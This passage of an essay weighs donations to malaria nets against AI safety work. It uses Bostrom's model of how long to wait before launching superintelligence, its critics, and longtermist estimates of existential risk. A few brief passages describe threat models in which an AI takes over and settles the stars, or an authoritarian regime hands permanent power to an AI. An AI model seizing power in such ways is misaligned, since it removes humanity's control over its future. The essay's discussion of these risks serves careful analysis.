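These thresholds apply only if everyone benefits. If only one person in ten got the treatment for ageing and the rest lived ordinary lives, the 97% threshold would fall to about 77%.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die without some large medical advance. In the working paper, he calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the copy on LessWrong, he calls it "plausible", which is a better word because the result depends so heavily on ending ageing.

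The paper takes a person-affecting view, but Bostrom told readers on LessWrong that he wouldn't argue it was the correct stance or the one he would take all things considered. He thinks it might be one part of a more complex view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He left the impersonal case for later work.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) found that deploying AGI at a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

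### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before launch and a 1 in 1,400 chance after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage of its current level each year. If P(t) is the risk after t years, a person's expected remaining life is:

40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − P(t))

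The first part is the time lived before launch. The second is the long life afterwards, multiplied by the chance of surviving until launch and the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to:

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g)

where g is the rate at which the risk falls. If it falls by 10% a year, g is about 0.105 and P* is about 19%. From a starting risk of 20%, that takes eight months. The table gives the best delay for a range of cases.

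| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk now | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 0 | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

In the paper's model, delays are longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves very fast, people soon have most of the benefit, and if it hardly improves, waiting gains them little. One cell in the paper gives 14.3 years instead of 31.4, an error a reader found by rebuilding the model.

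The model's rule is to launch once the risk falls to a set level, and each year of progress brings the world closer to that level. This addresses the same reader's fear that people following the model would postpone the launch forever, since the average person always has about 40 years left.

A more serious problem is that the model's death rate is too high. It gives everyone the same one-in-40 risk of dying each year, which would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times Bostrom's own figure of 170,000. This produces the right average lifespan but far too many early deaths, because most people are young and will die decades from now. The model therefore exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

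At the actual death rate of about 0.76% a year, P* is about 6% if the risk falls by 10% a year. The best delay from a 20% risk is then about 11 years instead of eight months. In practice it would be slightly shorter, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, launching at once would still be best.

### Discounting, diminishing value and the worst off

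Discounting favours waiting, because it reduces the value of years lived in distant centuries much more than that of years lived in the next few decades. A 3% discount rate lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44% when the choice is between building advanced AI now and never building it. The table shows how Bostrom's other assumptions change the best delay if the risk falls by 10% a year, using his original death rate.

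| How later years count | 20% risk now | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years equal | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 0 | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

People lose more by waiting if their lives would be better after launch. Diminishing value of additional years has the opposite effect, because people are then less willing to gamble the years they already expect for a small chance of many more. Using the actual death rate makes more difference than any of these changes.

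Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to people who are badly off, which favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch, and many of them would not live to see a safer one. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. The "full cup" view, on which years beyond about 70 add little, instead favours a much later launch.

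The child saved from malaria is poor but young, so these considerations conflict in her case. Her life expectancy is highest with a delay of about 19 years, and the 60-year-old's with a delay of about two, using the earlier survival figures and assuming a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. These estimates leave out differences in quality of life and any wait for treatment after launch. A donor who saves young children has helped the people who would gain most from a long delay.

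### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a system capable of AGI, because they can test the system itself and use its abilities in their research. He therefore divides the wait into the time before such a system exists and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely.

In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause is about nine months if today's risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 2.2 years if it is 80%.

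If people could also choose how fast to develop the system, then at a risk of 20% or 50% it would be best to skip the five years of research and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a risk of 80%, hurrying no longer helps, because the benefit of the research outweighs the five-year delay.

This advice depends on the burst of progress that Bostrom assumes. In his scenarios, the best pause is often exactly 1.3 years because the fast progress ends at that point. If having a finished system did not make safety research easier, people would have much less reason to hurry towards one. The model also leaves out the risks that working on a dangerous system might carry before anyone deploys it.

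Testing could work better than setting a launch date in advance. In another version, nobody knows the initial risk, but researchers test the system as they make it safer, launching sooner if it passes and later if it fails. In the same scenario, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

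### Would it justify killing most people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe can also be read as the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. The reader who rebuilt the timing model concluded from this that if a 97% chance of everyone dying is acceptable for the sake of 1,400-year lives, then by the same calculation it is acceptable for 97% of people to die for certain so that the other 3% can live that long. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares at all about future generations, it is better than the original gamble, because the survivors could have children.

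Bostrom replied that he meant the 97% figure to show only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. The figure ignores diminishing value and how benefits are distributed. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are identical. Even a fair lottery would leave the survivors and the dead with extremely unequal lives.

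The reader answered that the same objection applies to the later models. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the basic timing model favours launching when the risk is still 32%. Average life expectancy is then 774 years, but that average includes the 32% chance of extinction.

Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress also gives limited support to the people who would launch the system. They would knowingly expose everyone else to a lethal risk, which is closer to running the lottery than to standing by. The objection shows that a rise in average lifespan, however large, isn't enough to justify a launch. It doesn't show that they should never accept any risk, since governments permit roads and power stations that will predictably kill some people.

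### Children and the survival of humanity

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected on LessWrong that people want things Bostrom's calculation leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom had already considered concern for family. Grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people might want to hurry for their parents' sake, so he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He agreed that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in an analysis of existential risk, but he had set that analysis aside.

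The reader who rebuilt the model also estimated how much that wish could matter, by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date moves from eight months away to 11 years away. The life expectancy of people alive today would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. Ten years of delay beyond the date that is best for present people would therefore reduce their life expectancy surprisingly little, even with Bostrom's exaggerated death rate.

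It is harder to say how much people would give up for the future. Defenders of the paper pointed to falling birth rates and to research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, which found that people, when asked directly, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. Critics pointed to policies on climate change and nuclear waste that are designed for many decades ahead. Bostrom thinks governments act more as if they cared only about present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Even if he is right, a modest concern for the future is enough to change the launch date by a decade.

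### Living longer without superintelligence

The case for hurrying also weakens if people can live much longer without superintelligence. Several readers suggested that ordinary biotechnology might slow ageing first, or that people could preserve their brains and wait. One complained that Bostrom models many possible rates of safety progress but never estimates the chance of a medical breakthrough.

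Bostrom agreed that such a breakthrough would justify a longer wait. In the five-year scenario with a 50% risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate before launch drops to 1 in 1,400. Even if people didn't have the treatment yet, most could expect to survive a long delay if they were confident that it would arrive within five years. But he thinks progress on ageing has been slow and that any treatment might take a long time to reach everyone. He sees some chance that brain preservation already works, though hardly anyone signs up for it.

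He also thinks that AI short of superintelligence might speed up research on ageing, which would be another reason to pause late. This seems a fair reply, since the trends in lifespan described earlier give little reason to expect a breakthrough on ageing soon. An estimate of its probability would still help, because even a moderate chance would favour the young and make them more willing to wait.

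### Häggström on consent

The harshest criticism comes from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. Bostrom says he is only exploring a person-affecting view, but Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this statement a "deniability clause". He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leaving future generations for later work that may come too late.

Some readers took the paper as a recommendation. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised its message as "we should go for it" in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*. Bostrom had written that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote it too loosely, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

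Häggström also argues that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that it would be paternalistic to tell them they are wrong about their own interests. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he says Bostrom never mentions consent.

Bostrom's reply to Kulveit partly answers this. He argues that although a patient decides whether to have surgery, someone else can still work out the odds to inform that decision, and that who should decide about AI is a separate question. He expects the real decision to come from a process that is far from ideal. However, his surgery comparison makes consent hard to ignore, because a surgeon who operates without permission does wrong even if the odds are good. A majority vote wouldn't fully solve the problem either,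 because if most people are young and vote to wait, the old and sick lose what may be their only chance of a longer life.

### Safety research and pause campaigns

For a donor who counts only living people, safety research that leaves the date of AI unchanged has a clear advantage over a campaign for a pause. Any reduction in risk from the research is a gain, whereas a pause has to lower the risk enough to make up for the people who die during it. Assuming a 20% risk, 1,400-year lives and the actual death rate, a one-year pause must lower the risk by more than about 0.5 percentage points, or by more than 1.9 points at Bostrom's death rate.

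The next table compares some hypothetical projects. The last two columns show the reduction in risk that, without any delay, would benefit people alive today as much as each project would.

| Project | Fall in risk | Delay | Value at the actual death rate | Value at Bostrom's death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research that causes no delay | 1 point | None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Research that holds up a launch | 1 point | 3 months | 0.9 | 0.5 |
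| Pause once AGI is ready | 3 points | 1 year | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Pause that comes too early | 0.2 points | 1 year | −0.3 | −1.7 |

A well-timed pause could therefore be worth more than research, but a campaign might not produce one. Suppose a campaign might produce either of the pauses in the table. At the actual death rate, it does good on average unless the premature pause is more than about seven times as likely as the well-timed one. At Bostrom's rate, it does good on average only if the well-timed pause is more likely.

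Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire:

- It comes too early, and people refuse to pause again when it would help.
- Development moves to secret or military projects, or to less cooperative countries.
- Computing hardware keeps improving, so AI advances more suddenly once the pause ends.
- A temporary ban becomes permanent, and nobody ever gets the benefits.

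One critic replied that several of these describe a failed pause, and that a proper one would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms. But a donor to a pause campaign doesn't know which kind of pause will follow, so an estimate of the campaign's expected value should include the failures. It should also include possible side benefits, such as governments funding more safety research as an alternative to pausing.

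The kind of pause also matters. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer using its head start to take extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But a lead of a few months allows only a few months' pause. A government moratorium could last longer but might exempt the military or outlast its purpose. An international ban with inspections could close the military loophole, though it would be the most likely to become permanent. A donor who accepts his reasoning might give higher priority to funding better safety tests, or plans for a short joint US-China pause, than to a campaign to stop AI development now.

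The same reasoning weakens the objection that technical safety research speeds up AI. An earlier launch saves some people who would otherwise die before it. At the actual death rate, the benefit of launching a year earlier offsets about half a percentage point of added risk. The objection still holds if hurrying raises the risk by more than that.

All of this assumes that a good outcome ends ageing. A donor who expects AI to add only 20 years to people's lives has much less reason to mind a delay, and can judge it mainly by whether it makes catastrophe less likely.

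## The comparison when future people count

A donor who counts future people as much as present ones would judge delay very differently. The 170,000 people who die each day still matter, but they are few compared with the people who might live in later centuries. Launching AI a year later hardly changes how many people will live then, while a catastrophe could mean that none do.

### Ten million years of delay

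Bostrom made this argument in *Astronomical Waste*, the 2003 paper that also considered people alive today. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each of them, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. A total utilitarian, who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, no matter who has it, therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

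Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Suppose humanity could live among the stars for a billion years. Starting a year late would lose a billionth of the total, while lowering existential risk by one percentage point would add a hundredth, enough to make up for a delay of ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the break-even delay is actually longer.

A one-year pause had to lower the risk by about half a percentage point to benefit people alive today, but for a total utilitarian donor, one ten-millionth of a point is enough. The premature pause in the last section, which lowered the risk by 0.2 points and did harm on balance for people alive today, therefore looks very worthwhile to this donor. But the donor also has more to lose if the pause never ends. If a permanent ban on superintelligence meant that humanity never settled the stars, a chance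 of a few tenths of a percent that the pause became permanent would cancel its benefit.

Bostrom's conclusion doesn't require utilitarianism. It holds on any view that adds up what is good in people's lives and counts it equally whenever it occurs. It also holds with some discounting of the future, but not with a constant rate of 3% a year, which makes the whole future worth only about 33 years of the present.

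### What $5,000 does for people not yet born

Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future, meaning roughly everything more than a century away. They claim that in our most important decisions, such as how to spend money or choose a career, the best options overall are nearly the best for the far future and do much more good there than in the near future.

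They test this by comparing AI safety with malaria nets. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The $1 billion then lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or $1 trillion per percentage point. At that price, a donor who counts only people alive today would choose nets if AI didn't lengthen lives, and would find the choice close if AI lengthened them enormously.

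How much future people change the result depends on how many there will be. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is a trillion trillion. They also use a low estimate of a billion billion and a "restricted" one of 100 trillion, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad (2023), cites a much smaller figure from the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears. They project only 20 to 30 billion more births if women settle at an average of 1.66 children each.

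If lowering the risk by one percentage point costs $1 trillion, then $5,000 lowers it by 5 in 100 billion. The table shows how many future lives that adds on average.

| Future lives if there is no catastrophe | Lives added by $5,000 of AI safety |
|---|---|
| 25 billion (low birth rates continue) | About 1 |
| 100 trillion (restricted) | 5,000 |
| A billion billion (low) | 50 million |
| A trillion trillion (main) | 50 trillion |

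The same $5,000 spent on nets saves one child. In the first worked example, she gained 303 years on average, or about four ordinary lives. Even if she were certain to live for a thousand years, she would gain only about 14 ordinary lives. The length of her life greatly affected the comparison when only living people counted, but it now matters very little unless there are few future lives. Spending on nets and spending on safety are equally good if there are about 80 billion future lives, and safety is better if there are more.

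Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures. On the restricted estimate, their better-supported examples add fewer lives per $100 than nets, which add 0.025. Finding the remaining large asteroids adds 0.00003, and preventing pandemics adds 0.02. AI safety does well on that estimate only because of the assumed effect of the $1 billion. But safety work would have to cost 4,000 times as much as they suppose before nets became as good.

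They also say their argument depends on AI safety being neglected, which is less true now. When they wrote, the largest foundation in the field was spending less than $30 million a year.

### Could someone else take the child's place?

One of Nardo's readers asked why saving a child matters if a rich world could later create any number of happy people. This is a serious question for a total utilitarian, who counts a thousand good years the same whether the rescued child or someone new lives them.

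Suppose that after a good outcome people use all the available resources to support as much happy life as they can. If the child is alive, her thousand years use resources that would otherwise have supported somebody else. Saving her then adds only the years before AI arrives. With the usual inputs, the years gained are:

0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 15 = 37.5

Saving her is therefore worth about 38 years to a strict total utilitarian, compared with 303 to a person-affecting donor. The total utilitarian's figure is also lower than the 60 years she would gain if AI never came. Many people hold a view between these two, that creating a happy person is good but doesn't fully make up for a death. If a new person's years count half as much as hers, saving her is worth about 170 years.

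This reasoning assumes that people will fill the space available. People in today's rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, and people after a good outcome might do the same. In that case nobody would take the child's place if she died, so saving her would add her thousand years to the total. Such a future would also contain fewer people for safety work to protect. A total utilitarian who expects small populations therefore has two reasons to value nets more highly.

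Replaceability doesn't reduce the value of preventing extinction in the same way, because nobody would be left to create new people. But something other than people might replace humanity. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI that took over might settle other star systems and create vast numbers of digital minds. If those minds were conscious and had good lives, then on a total utilitarian view their lives would make up for much of the lost value. If they were miserable, the result could be worse than an empty universe.

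An impersonal donor therefore has to care about what happens after humanity survives. In another of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios, an authoritarian leader uses superintelligence to take over the world, then hands power to an AI with the same goals, so the regime never ends. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues more broadly for improving the future in ways other than preventing disaster. AGI's arrival might fix who holds power, and which values they follow, for a very long time. Work on those questions might help future people as much as work on keeping everyone alive.

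### What the child might change

So far, the comparison has counted future people only on the safety side. Saving the child could also affect future people, because she might have children of her own and might contribute to progress that benefits everyone later.

Her descendants add little if birth rates stay low. At 1.66 births per woman, each person accounts for about 0.83 people in the next generation, 0.69 in the one after, and so on, for a total of about five descendants. The total would be higher for now in Zambia, where families are larger, but close to zero wherever parents respond to a child's survival by having one fewer later, as Roodman found some do.

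The effect on progress could be larger. The researcher Carl Shulman imagined saving a drowning child 10,000 years ago, when about seven million people were alive. With 20 more years of life, the child would have brought forward all later progress by about 1/500,000 of a year. Among seven billion people, that adds about 14,000 years of life, 700 times what the child gained directly.

By the same calculation, saving a child today who lives 60 more years in a world of 8.2 billion people brings progress forward by about a quarter of a second. On Bostrom's figures, even that is worth more than two trillion lives. But on Greaves and MacAskill's cost estimate, $5,000 of safety work would be worth funding even if it delayed progress by 18 days, which is nearly seven million times as long as the time gained by saving the child. Anyone who counts the two trillion lives in favour of nets therefore has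 to count a much larger number in favour of safety work.

Short timelines further weaken the argument from progress. If AI arrives in 15 years, the child will be 20 and will have contributed almost nothing, and afterwards AI might do most of the research. Faster progress is also not obviously good if it brings dangerous technology sooner.

Vasco Grilo, who writes about cost-effectiveness on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more favourable to ordinary life-saving. In *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, he assumes, like Shulman, that one more person matters more when there are fewer people, so each life saved would be worth a thousand times as much if a catastrophe left a thousandth of the population. But such catastrophes are rare. Using the superforecasters' predictions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Grilo calculates that saving lives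 in such catastrophes has about 35% of the expected value of saving them in normal times, or 56% using the experts' predictions.

His calculation assumes that disasters become steadily rarer as they get larger, following a single curve. A reader objected that the worst events often have a different cause from the lesser ones, and that powerful new technology could be such a cause. AI fits that description well. If superintelligence could kill everyone without first causing a series of smaller disasters, we could learn little from the record of smaller disasters about how likely that was.

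Nobody can foresee most of the consequences of saving someone's life, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. The person might found a hospital or start a war. If a donor has no more reason to expect good surprises than bad ones, they can reasonably treat the two as cancelling out. This is harder to justify when there are real arguments on both sides. For instance, a larger population might speed up economic growth, which could end poverty sooner or bring a dangerous AI sooner.

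Greaves and MacAskill think preventing extinction avoids much of this difficulty. The effects of most actions may fade or become impossible to predict, but extinction is permanent, and human survival could also last a very long time. A donor who prevents extinction therefore makes a lasting difference, even without knowing the details of the future. Thorstad is less confident. He identifies three considerations that earlier calculations missed, each of which greatly changes the result, and infers that there are probably others. Safety work also has unpredictable side effects, since it might make AI arrive sooner. A donor who ignored every effect that nobody can estimate would mostly be counting the deaths that nets prevent.

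### If the danger never ends

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction can make safety work matter much less, because if humanity is likely to die out soon anyway, surviving this century doesn't lead to a long future.

His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is:

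v × (1 − r) / r

With a risk of 20% per century, that is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

Now suppose that safety work removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r on average, including the century just survived, so the benefit is f × r × v/r, or f × v. Removing all of this century's risk would therefore be worth only one century of human life, however large the risk was.

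The benefit of a percentage point is 0.01 × v/r. This is worth five years of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and 50 years if it is 2%. Bostrom's estimate is at least ten million years.

Thorstad also tries assumptions more favourable to safety work. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth 100 times the present one, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only 4.5 centuries. If the work instead cuts the risk by a tenth in every century, it is worth just over half a century. He compares humanity to someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will last a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it will last a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever happens this weekend, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

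This is a strong objection to the claim that safety work is astronomically valuable, but it doesn't show that nets are better. Five years of life for 8.2 billion people is 41 billion years, which would cost about $3.4 trillion to provide through nets at the usual $83 per year of life. Greaves and MacAskill's price for a percentage point was $1 trillion, and several of the estimates for AI safety were far lower. Of the estimates discussed so far, only Lewis's $7.7 trillion would make nets the better choice. Under Thorstad's simple model, a donor who counts future people should still usually choose safety, though it would do a few times or a few hundred times as much good as nets rather than trillions of times as much.

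The objection is more damaging when a project addresses only one of several dangers. In his paper on moral mathematics, Thorstad reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme to prevent engineered pandemics. In one of their models, saving a year of life costs $18 to $50. If the risk from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. If the programme also affects only this century's risk, the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000, far above the cost through GiveWell's charities.

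AI safety has the same weakness. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, and the part from AI at about one in ten. If the other dangers continued at roughly 7% per century, humanity could still expect to survive only about 13 more centuries after dealing with the risk from AI, far less than a billion years.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies to Thorstad that the continuing risk might be much lower than critics suppose. The economist Nicholas Stern used a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, which fellow economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at Stern's figure and 10,000 at Ng's. Someone who finds the two figures equally believable should expect humanity to last 5,500 years, the same as at a yearly risk of about 0.018%, which is much closer to Ng's figure.

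If the risk has always been low and will stay low, the future is more valuable, but this doesn't increase the value of safety work as much, because there is also very little risk to remove this century. In Thorstad's model the two effects cancel exactly, so the benefit is f × v at any level of risk. For safety work to be worth millions of years, the risk has to be high now and very low later.

### How aligned AI might end the danger

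Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and doubts the usual arguments for it. One argument is that humanity will become wiser, but it is unclear why wisdom should grow fast enough to cut the risk a thousandfold. Another is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they do on reducing pollution. He answers that new technology causes most of the danger, and that technology will keep advancing. He sets aside a third argument, that AI will end the danger, as too large for his paper.

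For most people who worry about AI, the main argument that the dangerous period will end is that an aligned superintelligence could end it. Such a system might detect a new virus before it spread, design defences against it, and stop anyone from building a hostile AI. It might also help people settle other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. If all that happened, the dangerous period would end within this century, and surviving it would make a very long future possible.

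Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* lists 18 premises that this case may need. Five of them concern whether AI would really end the danger:

- It is capable enough to deal with every other existential risk.
- It also prevents anyone from deploying a misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely, through every later version.
- No dangerous person or group ever gains control of it.
- There are no further threats that nobody has thought of.

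Each of these premises is easy to doubt. If making a deadly virus is easier than defending against one, AI might be able to prevent an attack only by watching everyone closely, which people might not accept. A careful developer might have to limit an AI's abilities to keep it safe, leaving it too weak to deal with other threats. An AI that did exactly what its owners wanted would protect humanity only as long as the right people owned it. The last premise seems the weakest, since nobody can list unknown dangers and check them.

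Rethink Priorities calculate that if all 18 premises were necessary and independent, a 75% chance of each would give a 0.56% chance of them all being true, and a 50% chance of each would give 0.00038%. They warn against taking these numbers seriously because the premises are related. For example, an AI that could prevent pandemics could probably also stop a rival AI. Multiplying a long list of probabilities in this way tends to give too low an answer. Only five of the premises are about ending the danger. The other 13 concern matters such as how large today's risk is and whether future lives will be good. If the five were independent, the chance of them all being true would be 24% at 75% each, or 3% at 50% each.

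The next table shows the value of reducing risk this century by one percentage point, in years of human life at today's population. If AI does not end the danger, the risk stays at 20% per century.

| Chance that surviving AI ends the danger | Later risk of 1 in 10,000 per century | Later risk of 1 in a million per century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| 0.00038% | 5 | 9 |
| 0.56% | 61 | 5,600 |
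| 3% | 320 | 31,000 |
| 24% | 2,400 | 240,000 |

If the chance is 3%, a percentage point is worth at least 60 times what it is in Thorstad's simple model, so the hypothesis can matter even if it is improbable. But a donor who uses the lower rows is still relying on one scenario, and most of the value comes from the possibility that an AI could keep the risk extremely low for a million years or more. Rethink Priorities think it reasonable to give the whole case a probability below 1%, and suggest that people who don't want small probabilities to determine their choices should look for other reasons to fund safety.

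### Would a rescue from extinction last?

Grilo has another objection, which doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Calculations like Bostrom's assume that probability removed from extinction goes to futures of average value, including the astronomically good ones that account for nearly all of that average. Grilo thinks most of that probability would go to futures only slightly better than extinction. In the extreme case, the last person might die in 2050 instead of 2049.

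He supports this with the record of ordinary charity. The measurable effects of a health programme fade within years or decades. He knows of no project whose measured benefits last for centuries, so he starts out very doubtful that safety work could produce benefits that last for millions of years.

One reader answered with the example of a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island, who can survive only by making a dangerous week-long journey on a raft. Surviving that week would give them about 60 more years, rather than just a few more days, because the danger is confined to the journey. If AI is the main threat and the future beyond it is either very good or nonexistent, preventing a catastrophe would have the same effect.

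Which picture fits depends partly on the safety work. Suppose a test catches one dangerous system in 2030, but the companies involved learn nothing and build another in 2032. The test has then delayed the danger by about two years, much as Grilo would expect. But a method that made every later system safe could change the whole future. Donors often can't tell in advance which kind of work they are funding. A donor who thought only one project in a hundred would have a lasting effect should divide the long-run benefit by 100. That still leaves 50 lives for $5,000 on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, but almost nothing on the demographers' projection.

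None of this changes the comparison for a person-affecting donor, who thinks a future that never happens harms nobody. Even small changes today affect who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will exist in a few generations. Bostrom's 2003 paper notes that a donor therefore usually makes no particular future person better or worse off. A person-affecting donor would still use the earlier comparison, in which a percentage point was worth at most around $190 billion without life extension and $1.2 trillion with very long lives.

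### Donors who are unsure

Many donors find something right in both views and could try to average them. Suppose a donor gives the total view a 10% chance of being correct. On the restricted estimate, $5,000 of safety work adds 5,000 future lives, which count as 500 at 10% confidence. The same amount spent on nets saves one child. Even if the donor gave the total view only a 0.1% chance, safety work would still be worth five times as much as the nets if each life counted equally.

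With this method, the view that gives the largest numbers determines the decision, even if the donor hardly believes it. Philosophers call this fanaticism. The method also assumes that a life counted under one view is worth the same as a life counted under the other, which is what the two views disagree about.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, chose to divide its money instead. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky called this approach "worldview diversification". A funder gives substantial resources to each view it finds highly plausible, then does as much good as it can by that view's standards. Karnofsky argued that each cause has diminishing returns, so a very large funder soon uses up the best opportunities in any one of them. He also argued that people with different values might agree to share resources this way if they didn't know how much influence each would have, and that a funder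 working in several fields learns more and can more easily move money if it changes its mind.

*Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future* quotes the organisation's description of how its two portfolios differ. The global health and wellbeing team judges grants by how much they improve health or wellbeing, and gives more weight to evidence and track record. It expects to see recognisable results within about ten years. The global catastrophic risks team judges grants by how much they lower the chance of an event that would endanger billions of people. It accepts weaker evidence, and some of its main assumptions may stay untested for decades. It also has difficulty learning from success, because success means that a catastrophe doesn't happen.

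Dividing the money avoids having to convert a malaria death into a fraction of a percentage point of existential risk, but someone still has to decide how much each portfolio gets. Rethink Priorities have built tools that help with this. Their cross-cause cost-effectiveness model compares health programmes with projects to reduce existential risk, in years of healthy life per dollar. It excludes any benefits of reducing existential risk that come after the year 3023. Even with that limit, reducing the risk by one percentage point could be worth up to ten years of life for all of humanity. Matching that with malaria nets would cost about $6.8 trillion. A donor who counts the next thousand years in full could therefore prefer safety work without believing in billions of years of space settlement.

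Grilo thinks this model is unfair to health programmes because it leaves out the long-run effects of saving lives. He prefers to judge every project by a single measure of health or wellbeing, with those effects included.

A second tool, the Moral Parliament, represents a donor's moral uncertainty with delegates for different moral views. The user chooses how many delegates each view gets and how they reach a decision, perhaps by bargaining or by averaging the value they place on each project. The decision rule can matter a great deal, because averaging may let a minority win if it places a very high value on a project, whereas bargaining tends to give each side part of the budget. The tool makes a donor's assumptions explicit, but the donor still has to decide how many delegates person-affecting views deserve.

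### How the largest funders divide their money

Coefficient Giving is the clearest example, because it is a major funder of both causes. Its public grants for AI safety came to $400 million in 2025, while it had planned to give about $100 million that year to GiveWell's recommendations. For 2026 it expects to spend about $1 billion on AI safety, and it has set aside $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations. On these figures, the ratio of AI safety funding to GiveWell funding fell from about four to one to about one to one in a year. The figures exclude its other health grants and its work on pandemics, so they don't fully show how it divides its budget.

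Coefficient called the extra money for 2026 a one-off surge and gave two practical reasons for its later commitments, the rising cost of saving a life and charities' need for time to grow. The change should therefore not be read as a new judgement about how much future people matter. Coefficient did not estimate how much AI changes the value of saving a life now, and the evidence-based standard it applies to health grants would make such an estimate hard to use.

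The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the AI company OpenAI, also divides its giving between health and AI. In October 2025 it announced a $25 billion commitment to research on curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against the risks of AI. It expects to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, about 1% of that commitment. Its health funding is aimed more at the faster medical progress Amodei hopes for than at work like GiveWell's nets, and it would help a child in Zambia only if the resulting treatments reached her.

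An ordinary donor has less reason than these organisations to split a gift, since a few thousand dollars won't use up the best opportunities in either cause. Someone who thinks the two causes deserve equal shares could check total giving to each and put the whole donation into whichever is getting too little. That would have been nets based on Coefficient's 2025 figures, but the choice is unclear from its 2026 figures.
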